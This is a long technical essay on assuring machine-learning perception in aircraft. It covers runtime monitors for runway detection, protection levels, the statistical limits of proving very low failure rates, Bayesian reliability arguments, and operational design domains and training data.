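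People disagree about how much care the learned component still needs. ASTM F3269 supports using runtime assurance with functions that have not gone through traditional development assurance, but warns against using it as "a substitute for poor complex function design". Brat and Pai keep the usual assurance obligations for the learned component, in case it interacts with the rest of the system in a hazardous way that nobody foresaw. This seems safer, because every monitor misses some errors and a worse network makes more errors that the monitor could miss.

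The monitor also has to act while the fallback can still recover. Suppose an aircraft on approach must stay within 30 metres of the runway's extended centreline, and faulty guidance makes it drift sideways at speed *v*. Detecting the fault and switching takes time *t*, and the fallback can then slow the drift at a rate *a*. The monitor must act before the aircraft's distance from the centreline reaches

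30 − *vt* − *v*²/2*a*

If *t* is one second and *a* is one metre per second squared, an aircraft drifting at 3 metres per second travels 3 metres during the delay and another 4.5 metres before it stops drifting, so the monitor can wait until the aircraft is 22.5 metres out. At 6 metres per second, the monitor must act at 6 metres, where the aircraft's position still looks normal. A limit on position alone would therefore act too late for fast drifts or be too sensitive for slow ones. Engineers have to calculate a boundary that depends on both position and speed. A wider safety margin will interrupt more approaches that would have ended well.

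### Checking a camera like a satellite receiver

The monitor in that example needs to know where the aircraft is. If the only source of that information is the network that it is supposed to check, the monitor needs another way to detect errors. The landing system that Valentin and colleagues describe in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* uses a version of RAIM, the consistency check from satellite navigation. It has five steps:

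1. The network estimates where each of the four runway corners lies in the image and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. Conventional software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit those estimates, using the runway's known dimensions and location.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from that position.
4. It compares these points with the network's estimates, divides each difference by the stated standard deviation, and adds up the squares.
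5. If the sum exceeds a threshold *T*, it rejects the image.

With eight coordinates and six unknowns, two surplus measurements remain for the check. If the network's errors follow the normal distributions it predicts, the probability that a good image exceeds the threshold *T* is e^(−*T*/2). Engineers can therefore choose the false-alarm rate in advance.

The researchers trained networks on 10,093 runway images and validated them on another 1,261. The average corner error was between 0.5 and 0.8 pixels, depending on the network. The stated uncertainties were slightly too small, and the researchers suggest increasing them by about 20 per cent for safety-critical use. One common mistake was to place the far end of the runway much too close, in one case by 184 metres. When the researchers introduced this error into all the validation cases, the resulting sums were clearly separate from the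 normal ones. But they had cropped every image around the runway, so the experiment did not test whether the system could find the right runway. They say real-world images need further study.

An example with invented figures shows what such a monitor can achieve. Suppose an aircraft makes one 90-second approach per flight hour and its camera takes ten images a second, for a total of 900. Suppose the network badly misplaces a corner in one image in 1,000, or 0.9 images per flight hour, and each such error makes the corners inconsistent by eight times the normal scatter. The table gives the results for three thresholds.

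| False-alarm chance per good image | False alarms per flight hour | Share of bad images missed | Undetected bad images per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.9 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.009 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.00009 | 8 × 10⁻³ | 7 × 10⁻³ |

If every undetected bad image caused a major failure condition, the most sensitive setting would meet the limit for both light and large aeroplanes, but it would also reject at least one good image on about 59 per cent of approaches. The middle setting gives a false alarm only once in about 110 flight hours, but exceeds the light-aeroplane limit five times over. A better network would help without this trade-off, since halving its error rate would halve the figures in the last column and leave the false alarm rate unchanged.

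False alarms can be dangerous too. Suppose every rejected image makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb away, and one in a million of these unnecessary go-arounds ends in a fatal accident. At the most sensitive setting, the false alarms alone would use up about 59 per cent of the 10⁻⁶ allowance for a catastrophic failure condition on a light single-engine aeroplane. The software could wait for several rejections in a row before switching to the fallback, but the fallback may need that time.

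Everything so far assumes that a bad image has inconsistent corners. Four corners placed consistently on a parallel taxiway would still pass the check. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their check gets worse as the corner errors become more correlated, and cannot detect a fault when they are perfectly correlated. If one bad image in 100 had consistent corners, about 0.009 such images per flight hour would get through at any of the three settings, which is 90 times the light-aeroplane limit for a major failure condition.

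Passing the check also doesn't tell the crew how wrong the position could still be. Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate a protection level, a distance that the position error should exceed only with a stated small probability, even if the monitor has missed a fault. For each direction,

protection level = *g* × λ + *k* × σ

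Here λ is the size of the inconsistency, relative to normal scatter, at which the chance of missing a fault equals the permitted miss rate. The factor *g* converts λ into position error for the corner and direction where a fault would do the most harm and be hardest to detect. The second term covers ordinary random error, where σ is the standard deviation of the position and the permitted risk determines *k*.

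At the middle setting in the table, λ is 8 if the designers accept a miss rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴. If *g* is 2 metres and ordinary error adds 4 metres, the protection level is 20 metres. The crew can use the guidance if the operation tolerates an error of 25 metres. If the operation tolerates only 15 metres, the system has to flag its guidance as unavailable, even if the actual error at that moment is 1 metre.

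The formula depends on how often faults occur. Operators have years of records for satellites, but no comparable figures exist for networks that locate runway corners, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with the same probability. With only four corners, their method can also cover only one faulty corner at a time. Misplacing the far end of the runway moves two corners, so a four-corner protection level would not cover that mistake, although the earlier experiment detected it. Adding other points, such as the markings at the runway threshold, would let the method cover more faults at once.

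### Can anything simpler check what a camera sees?

The FAA funded a project on assurance for machine learning that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. The project assessed runtime assurance together with contingency management, which covers what an aircraft should do after something goes wrong. Its final report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring and on how people work with these systems. Critics of runtime assurance have concerns about both research topics.

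One concern about monitoring is that checking perception may take the same ability as perceiving. A monitor for a flight-control function can read speed and height from certified instruments, but a monitor that checks whether a camera has found a runway seems to need to detect the runway itself. If conventional software could do that, the original network would be unnecessary, so the monitor may have to be another network, which would also need assurance. Brat and Pai recommend that a monitor be simpler than the function it watches, and that conditions that make the function fail should not affect the monitor. A second network using the same camera would be no simpler than the first, and the same glare would affect both.

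Supporters can reply that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. The corner check uses only geometry and a database, so it works without recognising a runway. An independent position estimate could catch some of the errors that the corner check misses. An estimate with an error of 20 metres would be too inaccurate to guide an aircraft onto a narrow runway, but it could still show that the aircraft is heading for a taxiway 150 metres to one side.

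This is a good reply when such an estimate exists. However, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues see camera guidance as especially promising where satellite signals are unavailable or degraded, and there the most obvious cross-check is missing. An inertial system, which works out position from the aircraft's own accelerations, could provide an estimate for a while, but its error grows with time. Engineers could also use a detector for unfamiliar images, if they can show that it is reliable enough.

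The reply is weaker for the traffic detector. A runway's corners are at known positions, but no database lists where a glider without a transponder should be. If the network misses the glider, its output is the same as for an empty sky, and the monitor has nothing to compare that output with. Radar could help, but only if it could detect the glider on its own.

### Who takes over

Handing control back to the pilot works only if the pilot is ready to take over. Peterson and colleagues assume that air-taxi companies will begin with highly trained pilots who have significant experience of vertical flight. When the monitor rejects the advanced software, these pilots would continue with simpler controls. Peterson and colleagues consider this reasonable if the pilots know that the system can switch and it clearly announces when it does. But they expect companies to move later to minimally trained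 pilots, who would be unlikely to recover the aircraft manually.

Even a skilled pilot needs time to notice the warning, understand it and act. Suppose this takes five seconds in the drifting approach, instead of the one second allowed for an automatic switch. At 3 metres per second, the monitor would have to act when the aircraft is 10.5 metres from the centreline instead of 22.5. At 6 metres per second, no setting would work, because the aircraft would cover the 30 metres before the pilot acted. A pilot who has watched hundreds of uneventful automatic landings may well take longer than five seconds.

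Peterson and colleagues propose collecting large amounts of data on the advanced software during the period with trained pilots. These data could later support certifying the software as the primary system. The network itself would then need to meet a high DAL, which leads back to the problem of showing that its error rate is low enough.

The other solution is an automatic fallback, which works best when there is a safe action that doesn't depend on the network's output. An aircraft that is taxiing can usually stop. An aircraft on approach can usually climb away on a route that a conventional autopilot can fly without a view of the runway. Limiting the learned component is a strong option for these uses, provided the monitor catches errors early enough. The traffic detector has no such safe action, because a manoeuvre made without knowing where the other aircraft is would be as likely to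 lead towards it as away from it.

Climbing away also just postpones the landing. If the camera system rejects its own guidance in haze, it may reject it again on the next attempt. A pilot may be able to land by eye or divert to an airport with radio landing guidance. An aircraft with no pilot and no other means of landing can keep climbing away and trying again only until it runs low on fuel.

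## The case that the required certainty cannot be shown

Sceptics argue that even if a learned component were safe enough for an airliner, nobody could show it before the aircraft entered service. This argument is older than today's neural networks and was first made about ordinary software. Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can demonstrate failure rates as low as aviation's strictest limits. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached much the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

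### Three billion hours

The zero-error formula for test images has a counterpart for flight hours. If a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it gets through *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). At 95 per cent confidence, the highest rate that a clean test cannot rule out is given by

e^(−λ*T*) = 0.05

λ*T* = ln 20 ≈ 3

So *T* hours without a failure support a rate of at most 3/*T* with 95 per cent confidence (the rule of three). Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that if the true rate were above the bound, a test without failures would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of happening. That is different from a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below the bound.

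Under the rule, showing that a system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour takes three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a thousand years. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies day and night would wait an average of 114 years for one failure.

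Developers have far fewer hours than this. By 2025, Ailumina Vista, a traffic detector for helicopters built on Daedalean's technology, had a little over 1,200 hours of flight testing. Even if it never failed in that time and its software never changed, those hours would only support an upper bound of 2.5 × 10⁻³ failures per hour. That is two and a half times the limit for a minor failure condition, and 2.5 million times the limit for a catastrophic one on a large aeroplane.

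Littlewood and Strigini express the same weakness as a prediction. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure should estimate the chance of another *t* failure-free hours as *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,200 failure-free hours, that gives an even chance of another 1,200 and one chance in eleven of another 12,000.

### Attempts to shorten the test

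Developers usually fix faults as they find them, so the final version should be more reliable than its test record suggests. But later fixes improve reliability less, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that had been tested for 6,380 units of running time by its 40th failure and 74,364 by its 130th. Its estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 units to 1,054, so almost twelve times the testing produced less than four times the reliability. In data on some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

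A fix can also introduce a new fault. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the only way to be sure it hasn't is to run the fixed version for a long time. The problem is worse for a neural network, because the hours flown before retraining are little evidence that the retrained version is reliable.

Redundancy doesn't solve this problem either. Butler and Finelli consider separately written programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they fail together once in ten million hours instead. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and engineers who assumed independence would believe the system was a thousand times safer than it was.

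Simulation has helped more. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), written twenty years after they submitted their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing allows much longer tests. But the main doubt then becomes whether the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct can be trusted.

### How conventional software escapes

Conventional software is approved at level A without three billion hours of testing, because authorities accept traced requirements, reviews and tests in place of a measured failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on methods that predict software reliability from development data. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's statement that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

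Littlewood and Strigini criticized the authorities' position, which they paraphrased as demanding a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, accepting some other, insufficient method. Some people called this paraphrase a caricature. The British authority certified the Airbus A320, but *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the authority's head of avionics, admitting that it could not establish what it wanted to know about the aircraft's software "to a fully verifiable level".

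Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article contains a better justification for the practice. Reviews and proofs aim to remove every mistake, so they are evidence that a program may have none. A program with no mistakes never fails, so its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour and any other limit. An engineer who is 95 per cent sure that a short, heavily reviewed program is perfect can be at least 95 per cent sure that it will not fail during a fleet's whole life of 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the 10⁻⁹ limit has only about a 91 per cent chance of not occurring in that time. It is unclear whether anyone can justify the 95 per cent figure, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that the industry has collected little evidence on how well its practices work.

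This argument doesn't work for a perception network, because nobody thinks such a network is perfect. The requirements for the airport-sign reader allow errors, and tests found some. Once engineers know that an error rate is above zero, they have to measure it, which again requires the three billion hours. They might instead be able to prove a small network correct if it has a complete formal specification, but no such specification exists for recognising a runway.

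### Where Bloomfield and Rushby would place trust

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) generalise this difference in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They argue that someone should understand a critical component's behaviour almost completely before people rely on it, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They would therefore put as little trust as possible in the learned parts and as much as possible in simpler, conventionally built "guards" around them. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they say that engineers can assure traditional software because they know exactly how it works, whereas a learned part is an untrusted black box that something outside it has to check while the system runs.

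Supporters of runtime assurance would agree with all of this, but Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic about perception. A guard judges whether an action is safe using a model of the surroundings, such as a list of nearby aircraft and their positions. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) argues that nobody can assure the accuracy of such a model when a learned perception system builds it. Even a flawless guard would then approve a turn towards a glider that is missing from the list. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the guard may need its own neural network, but ask that this network differ from the one it checks and that no single failure can cause an accident.

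They also expect difficult cases to have a fat tail, meaning that many situations, each very rare, together account for much of the risk. Suppose a network mishandles 10,000 different situations and each arises once in ten million flight hours. The network would then fail about once every 1,000 hours. A 1,200-hour trial would reveal about one of these situations, and fixing it would lower the failure rate by only 0.01%. If a single fault had caused all the failures, fixing the one found in the same trial would have eliminated them.

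Van Dijk's comparison with pilots is a fair reply to the demand for near-complete understanding, since nobody understands a pilot's eyesight that well either. But authorities have a long record of how pilots perform and no such record for a new network.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A summed budget of bounds assumes that its authors thought of every hazard. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to deal with an assumption like this, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false:

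P(failure) ≤ P(failure if the list is complete) + P(the list is incomplete)

By this reasoning, a total of 10⁻⁹ requires at least 99.9999999 per cent confidence that the list is complete. Past success could never justify that much confidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of success next time at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a team's last 20 hazard lists were all complete, the same formula would leave a 4.5 per cent chance that the next one isn't. Even that estimate is optimistic, because some of the lists counted as complete may omit hazards that haven't yet been discovered.

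Neural networks make this worse because they fail in ways that people would not. Daedalean's landing system mistook a river for a runway, an error that an engineer at a desk would probably not have listed. The team discovered it because the test aircraft happened to fly past the river.

But the inequality is much too pessimistic for everyday use. Conventional aircraft also have hazard lists that might be incomplete, and an unlisted hazard doesn't make every flight fail. If a system has flown 3,000 hours without a failure, any unlisted hazard on those routes probably causes a failure less than once in 1,000 hours. A 4.5 per cent chance that one exists then adds at most about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour to the expected failure rate. A system with a limit of 10⁻⁴ per hour could stay within it despite this addition, but the addition is 45,000 times a limit of 10⁻⁹.

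### Letting earlier evidence count

That estimate combined a belief held before the test with the test result. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) does this rigorously, and it is the main constructive reply to the sceptics. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate before testing begins. Zhao and colleagues observe that engineers seldom know enough to specify one. If they choose a distribution for convenience, its extra assumptions can determine the result, especially when the test shows no failures. CBI needs only a partial belief, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻³". It then calculates the least favourable result across all the prior distributions that fit this belief.

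Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that a system has no dangerous faults, and it then flies 1,200 hours without a failure. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a formula for the lowest chance that it will fly another 12,000 hours without one.

1. The remaining 5 per cent is the chance that the system is flawed. A very bad system would probably have failed the test, and a very good one would survive the next 12,000 hours anyway, so the worst case lies in between. Here it is one failure per 4,900 hours.
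2. A system that bad would have had a 78 per cent chance of passing the test, whereas a perfect one was certain to pass.
3. The clean test therefore lowers the chance that the system is flawed from 5 per cent to 4.0 per cent.
4. A flawed system has a 9 per cent chance of surviving the next 12,000 hours. The overall chance of survival is at least 96.4 per cent.

Bloomfield and Rushby use this result as a rule of thumb that *n* hours without a failure support about 10*n* more, given 95 per cent prior confidence. Operators could start with a few aircraft and use each period without a failure to justify a longer one. Five such steps, starting from 1,200 hours, would take the fleet past 90 million hours.

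With no testing, the guarantee would have been 95 per cent, so 1,200 hours without a failure raised it by only 1.4 percentage points, to 96.4 per cent. If the engineers had started at 50 per cent, the same hours would have raised the guarantee only to about 60 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini had reached a similar result with ordinary Bayesian inference. In their example, an observer who accepts a median time to failure of a million hours after a 1,000-hour test must have thought beforehand that the system had an almost even chance of lasting a million hours.

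The belief in perfection is also fragile. As Salako and Muhammad explain, if it is the only prior belief, a single failure reduces the guarantee to zero, however many successes surround it. With a learned component, engineers would do better to start from a belief that the failure rate of the whole system, including its filters and monitors, is low. Suppose they want to be 95 per cent confident that this rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and already have some confidence, θ, that it is below 10⁻⁶. In the worst case, any system that misses the 10⁻⁶ goal has a rate just above 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues' theorem, applied to flight hours instead of miles driven, then requires a clean test of

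*T* = ln(0.95(1 − θ) / 0.05θ) / (10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁶)

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 327,000 |
| 80% | 173,000 |
| 90% | 83,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires 300,000 hours of testing, although it uses "confidence" in a different sense. Engineers who start with 50 per cent confidence therefore save no testing. Those who start at 90 per cent save almost three quarters of it, and those who start at 95 per cent need none because they already have the required confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) finds that the method could make testing feasible for self-driving cars if confidence is already fairly high.

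Zhao and colleagues suggest that the 90 per cent prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that work without machine learning, such as one that brings a car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional means. These are the guards that Bloomfield and Rushby want. Engineers could gain prior confidence in this way in an approach system that can climb away under a conventional autopilot, at least for errors that its monitor can catch. The traffic detector has no such fallback, so prior confidence in it would have to come largely from tests of the network, and engineers cannot count those tests again as new evidence.

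The standard calculations also assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation can produce dangerously optimistic claims.

### Limits that testing can reach

The sceptics' arithmetic is a very strong objection at the 10⁻⁹ limit but a much weaker one at less strict limits. The table applies the rule of three to a trial fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

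| Limit per flight hour | Where it applies | Failure-free hours | Time for 100 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | Minor, light or large aeroplane | 3,000 | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁴ | Major, light single-engine | 30,000 | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁵ | Major, large; hazardous, light single-engine | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁶ | Catastrophic, light single-engine | 3 million | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous, large | 30 million | 100 years |
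| 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic, large | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A manufacturer could realistically reach 10⁻⁴ and, with a lot of money or a fleet already in service, 10⁻⁵. The equipment could record its output during the trial without showing it to the pilot, so a failure would harm nobody. Someone would still have to check the recordings against another source, because the recordings alone would not show that the detector had missed a glider.

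The original sceptics allowed for this. Butler and Finelli call failure rates below 10⁻⁷ "ultrareliability" and say that engineers must either accept less demanding requirements or give up on measuring reliability by experiment, though they find neither option very appealing. Littlewood and Strigini deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit, because what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They also describe avoiding the problem by designing the surrounding system so that the software never needs an extremely low failure rate. British nuclear guidance from the early 1990s took this approach and did not allow the assumption that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

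Engineers can also test some systems faster than they run in service. Butler and Finelli calculate that a flight-control program handling ten inputs a second would need more than a million years of testing at the strictest level. A system that handles one input a day would need only 1.3 years, if engineers could test it at ten inputs a second. The traffic detector falls between these. If a relevant encounter happens once every ten flight hours, 30,000 hours contain about 3,000 encounters, and test pilots who staged ten an hour could fly them in 300 hours. That would support a limit of 10⁻⁴, provided the staged encounters were as varied and difficult as real ones. At the same pace, a limit of 10⁻⁹ would still take 30 million hours.

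## Can flight conditions be described, sampled and recognised?

Any statistical bound on a learned component, like the staged encounters, is good evidence only if the test data represent future flights. This is the first point on which the four views disagree. Supporters of statistical bounds think careful developers can show that the data are representative. Sceptics doubt that anyone can, at least for the strictest limits. Engineers who prefer proofs or monitors try to rely less on the assumption, but they still depend on it for camera images.

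A short inequality shows how much is at stake. Let p(test) be the network's true error rate on the kind of images from which engineers drew the test set, and p(service) its error rate in flight. Then

p(service) ≤ p(test) + d

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that testing and service give to any one set of images. Suppose one image in 1,000 in service shows a kind of scene that the test sampling could never have produced. Then d is at least 0.001. A million test images without an error would bound p(test) at about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, but the error rate in service could be more than seventy times that. Another million images of the same kind would not help.

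To keep d small, engineers have to describe the conditions the aircraft will meet and draw a test sample that matches them. If they cannot do both well enough, the aircraft has to recognise in flight when an image is unfamiliar.

### Writing the conditions down

EASA separates the operational domain, which lists the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD), which lists the conditions for the learned component in finer detail. For example, the operational domain might list only "approaches by day", but the ODD would also have to include the range of image brightness and how often each level occurs.

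EASA's draft guidance asks applicants to trace one list to the other but does not prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose one with five steps:

1. Describe the system, its users and the tasks it shares with them.
2. Tabulate the conditions in which the whole system will operate.
3. Break the system's function down until it is clear which part the network performs.
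4. Tabulate the network's own parameters, with their ranges and distributions.
5. Use that table to help choose the network's inputs.

They tried the method on PYCASX, a collision-avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress a very large table of advisories. The method produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. This doesn't show that the ODD is complete, because a more detailed list can still leave something out.

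Collision avoidance is also an easy case, because a table of parameters can describe every input the network will get. Werner and colleagues mention a hybrid design called Safety Net that saves memory while keeping the compressed advisories correct. With such a design, it hardly matters how often each kind of encounter occurs.

For a camera, the parameters describe the situation in which an image is taken, not the image itself. *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection, 2023) introduced a public dataset for runway detection and defined its ODD mostly as ranges of aircraft position and attitude. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) tightened those ranges. Its ODD covers aircraft 280 to 6,000 metres from the start of the runway, within 3 degrees of the centreline, on a path 1.8 to 5.2 degrees steep. It allows up to 30 degrees of roll at 6,000 metres but only 10 degrees in the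 last 2,500 metres. The runway must have the usual white stripes at its threshold, and the weather must be good.

Even these limits are less sharp than they look. Mapping services and flight simulators place the same runway a few metres apart, so the same aircraft position can be just inside the ODD in one and just outside it in another. Roll, pitch and yaw also affect one another when software applies them in sequence. Bougacha and colleagues therefore added a band around the ODD, in which a parameter may go beyond its normal range but not beyond twice the limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this band, and one trained on runways from both the ODD and the band found 7,808.

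The reverse problem, that a network can fail well inside the ODD's limits, is more serious. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues checked the original LARD images against an ODD of this kind and found only 64 per cent of the synthetic training images inside it. They trained a small detector on those and tested it on 2,212 images of other runways. By their figures, it made errors on about 22 per cent of the test images outside the permitted positions and attitudes and about 20 per cent of those inside, so the ODD parameters were almost no help in predicting this network's errors.

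Cima and colleagues give an example of what such lists miss. A network trained to detect aircraft labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a tapering part of the body that Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* calls the rotor pylon. From a distance, the pylon has much the same outline as a cone, and the network had apparently learned to associate this shape with helicopters. That explanation is plausible, though one picture does not prove it. No list of altitudes, light levels and weather types would have included objects shaped like part of an R66.

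Cima and colleagues recount an older story, which they describe as folklore, about a network that seemed to recognise tanks but was really responding to the time of day at which the photographs were taken. A parameter list would have prevented that mistake, because tabulating time of day against the presence of a tank would have shown that the two went together. For the cone, engineers would instead need methods that show which parts of an image influenced the answer, or that generate images to which the network responds strongly. Cima and colleagues recommend using these methods to look for evidence that the network uses its data wrongly. As with ordinary testing, finding no such evidence doesn't prove that the network uses its data correctly.

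Familiar conditions can also combine in unfamiliar ways. A network may have been trained on snow by day and clear runways at night, but never on snow at night. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, asks whether such a combination should count as unfamiliar if the network handles it well, and proposes withholding random combinations from training to find out. Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, adapts EASA's definition of a corner case as a situation that is rare on at least two ODD parameters at once. Twenty parameters with five bands each give 4,750 pairs of bands, which a test campaign could cover. It could not cover every full combination, so it would have to assume that few problems arise only when three or more conditions combine.

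### Drawing a sample that matches

A European project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) spent two years testing tools that might show whether a dataset is good enough. According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the European Union's Horizon Europe programme funded the project and EASA managed it. Three organisations did the work: Airbus Protect, a risk-management company owned by Airbus; LNE, the French national testing laboratory; and Numalis, a software company that specialises in the reliability of AI.

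*MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) describes three use cases. One network transcribes air traffic controllers' speech in several accents, with a target of at most 10 per cent wrong words. Another detects dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, with a target of 95 per cent accuracy. The third use case is the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system. The team tried methods on small practice datasets first, then on larger ones, and finally on the aviation data.

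| Property | Methods tried or reviewed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Data are complete and representative | Indirect measures, such as entropy and similarity between samples | Helpful for organising an expert's review of tables and images; no helpful results for speech |
| Accuracy carries over to new data | Generalisation bounds | Precise for moderately sized networks, inconclusive for deep ones |
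| Output stays stable when inputs change | Statistical tests, formal proofs, field trials | Tests and proofs both suitable, but most proofs are local; field trials give less confidence |

The first row matters most here. The team identified more than fifteen factors that affect completeness and representativeness, and no tool could isolate even a few of them. Galibert and colleagues call the information from all the methods "fuzzy" and say it needs rigorous expert analysis. They dismissed few methods outright, but recommend combining several because none was sufficient alone.

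Better tools may not change this, because nobody knows the full extent or distribution of runway images. Galibert and colleagues point out that both must be known to measure objectively how complete a sample is.

They also describe a conflict between teaching a network rare conditions and keeping the data representative of real flights. A network learns rare conditions only if the data contain more of them than real flights do. Engineers can correct for the extra rare cases in a test set if they know what share of real flights each condition makes up. The overall error rate is then the sum of *w* × *p* over all the conditions, where *w* is a condition's share and *p* is the network's error rate in it. If they don't know the shares, they can use the error rate in the worst condition as an upper limit on the overall rate for any mix, because a weighted average is never higher than its largest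 member.

This is probably the best reply a supporter of statistical bounds can give, because it removes the need to predict where customers will fly. It is also feasible. Bounding the average error rate at one in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 independent images without an error. Bounding it separately in each of 30 conditions, with 95 per cent confidence that all 30 bounds hold, takes about 6,400 images per condition, or 192,000 in all. But the list of conditions still has to be complete, and the images within each condition still have to be a fair sample of it, which thousands of foggy images from three airports would not be.

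### New airports and artificial images

Real images of rare conditions are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect, so developers generate artificial ones. *LARD* defines two useful tests for networks trained on artificial images to find runways. The first uses artificial images of runways that were not in the training data. The second uses real footage of the same runways as in training, so a drop in performance cannot be due to a change of airport.

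The first LARD dataset covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80 per cent of commercial air traffic. Bougacha and colleagues started again with the world's 300 busiest airports and kept the 260 whose satellite imagery was good enough. They produced about 110,000 images using three mapping services and two flight simulators, and reserved about half the airports for testing. On those airports, their detector scored 0.967 out of 1 for runways inside the ODD. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half the area the two boxes covered together.

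That is a good result for new airports, but the test images differ from images taken in flight. All are artificial and show good weather. The team drew aircraft positions evenly from the permitted ranges instead of taking them from flight records, and discarded images with missing runway markings or badly distorted terrain. These choices are sensible for comparing detectors, but they make the test set less representative of what a camera would see. A network trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on those from the other four sources, while a network trained on all five had the best average. If a score doesn't carry over from one simulator to another, engineers have little reason to assume that it carries over to a camera.

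In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested runway detectors on real photographs that Airbus took from an aircraft landing at US airports. For training, they had 1,000 real daytime images from 19 airports and generated 10,000 artificial images of 199 airports with the flight simulator X-Plane. The test set was 200 daytime and 200 night images, all real, from eight other airports. The scores are average precision, out of 100, which is higher when a detector finds runways and places the box around them accurately.

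| Training images | Score by day | Score at night |
|---|---|---|
| Real, daytime only | 58.6 | 15.2 |
| Artificial, half day and half night | 57.6 | 43.2 |
| Both, mixed at random | 66.8 | 43.4 |
| Both, with extra training to represent real and artificial runways alike | 67.5 | 43.8 |

By day, artificial images worked about as well as real ones for training. A version trained only on artificial daytime images scored 59.0, against 58.6 for the one trained on real images. However, it was trained on ten times as many images, from more than ten times as many airports, so variety may have made up for a lack of realism.

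The network trained on real daytime images lost about three quarters of its score at night. Training on artificial night images recovered much of that loss, but every network trained this way still scored at least a quarter lower at night than by day, and adding real daytime images hardly helped. Chigot and colleagues used only eight test airports and warn that their automatic labels for real images may contain errors. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the drop at night is far too large for these limitations to explain.

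A daytime test would not have revealed this drop. Everyone knows to list night as a condition, so in practice a developer would have tested it or excluded it from the ODD. The worry is conditions with a similar effect that nobody has thought to list. A new airport can be one, as it was for Daedalean's landing system.

### Recognising an unfamiliar image

A gap in the list or the sample does less harm if the aircraft detects unfamiliar input and stops relying on the network. Many runtime monitors depend on this out-of-distribution detection. The network's own uncertainty estimate is a poor substitute because, as Valentin and colleagues warn, the network may be highly confident and badly wrong on an image unlike its training data.

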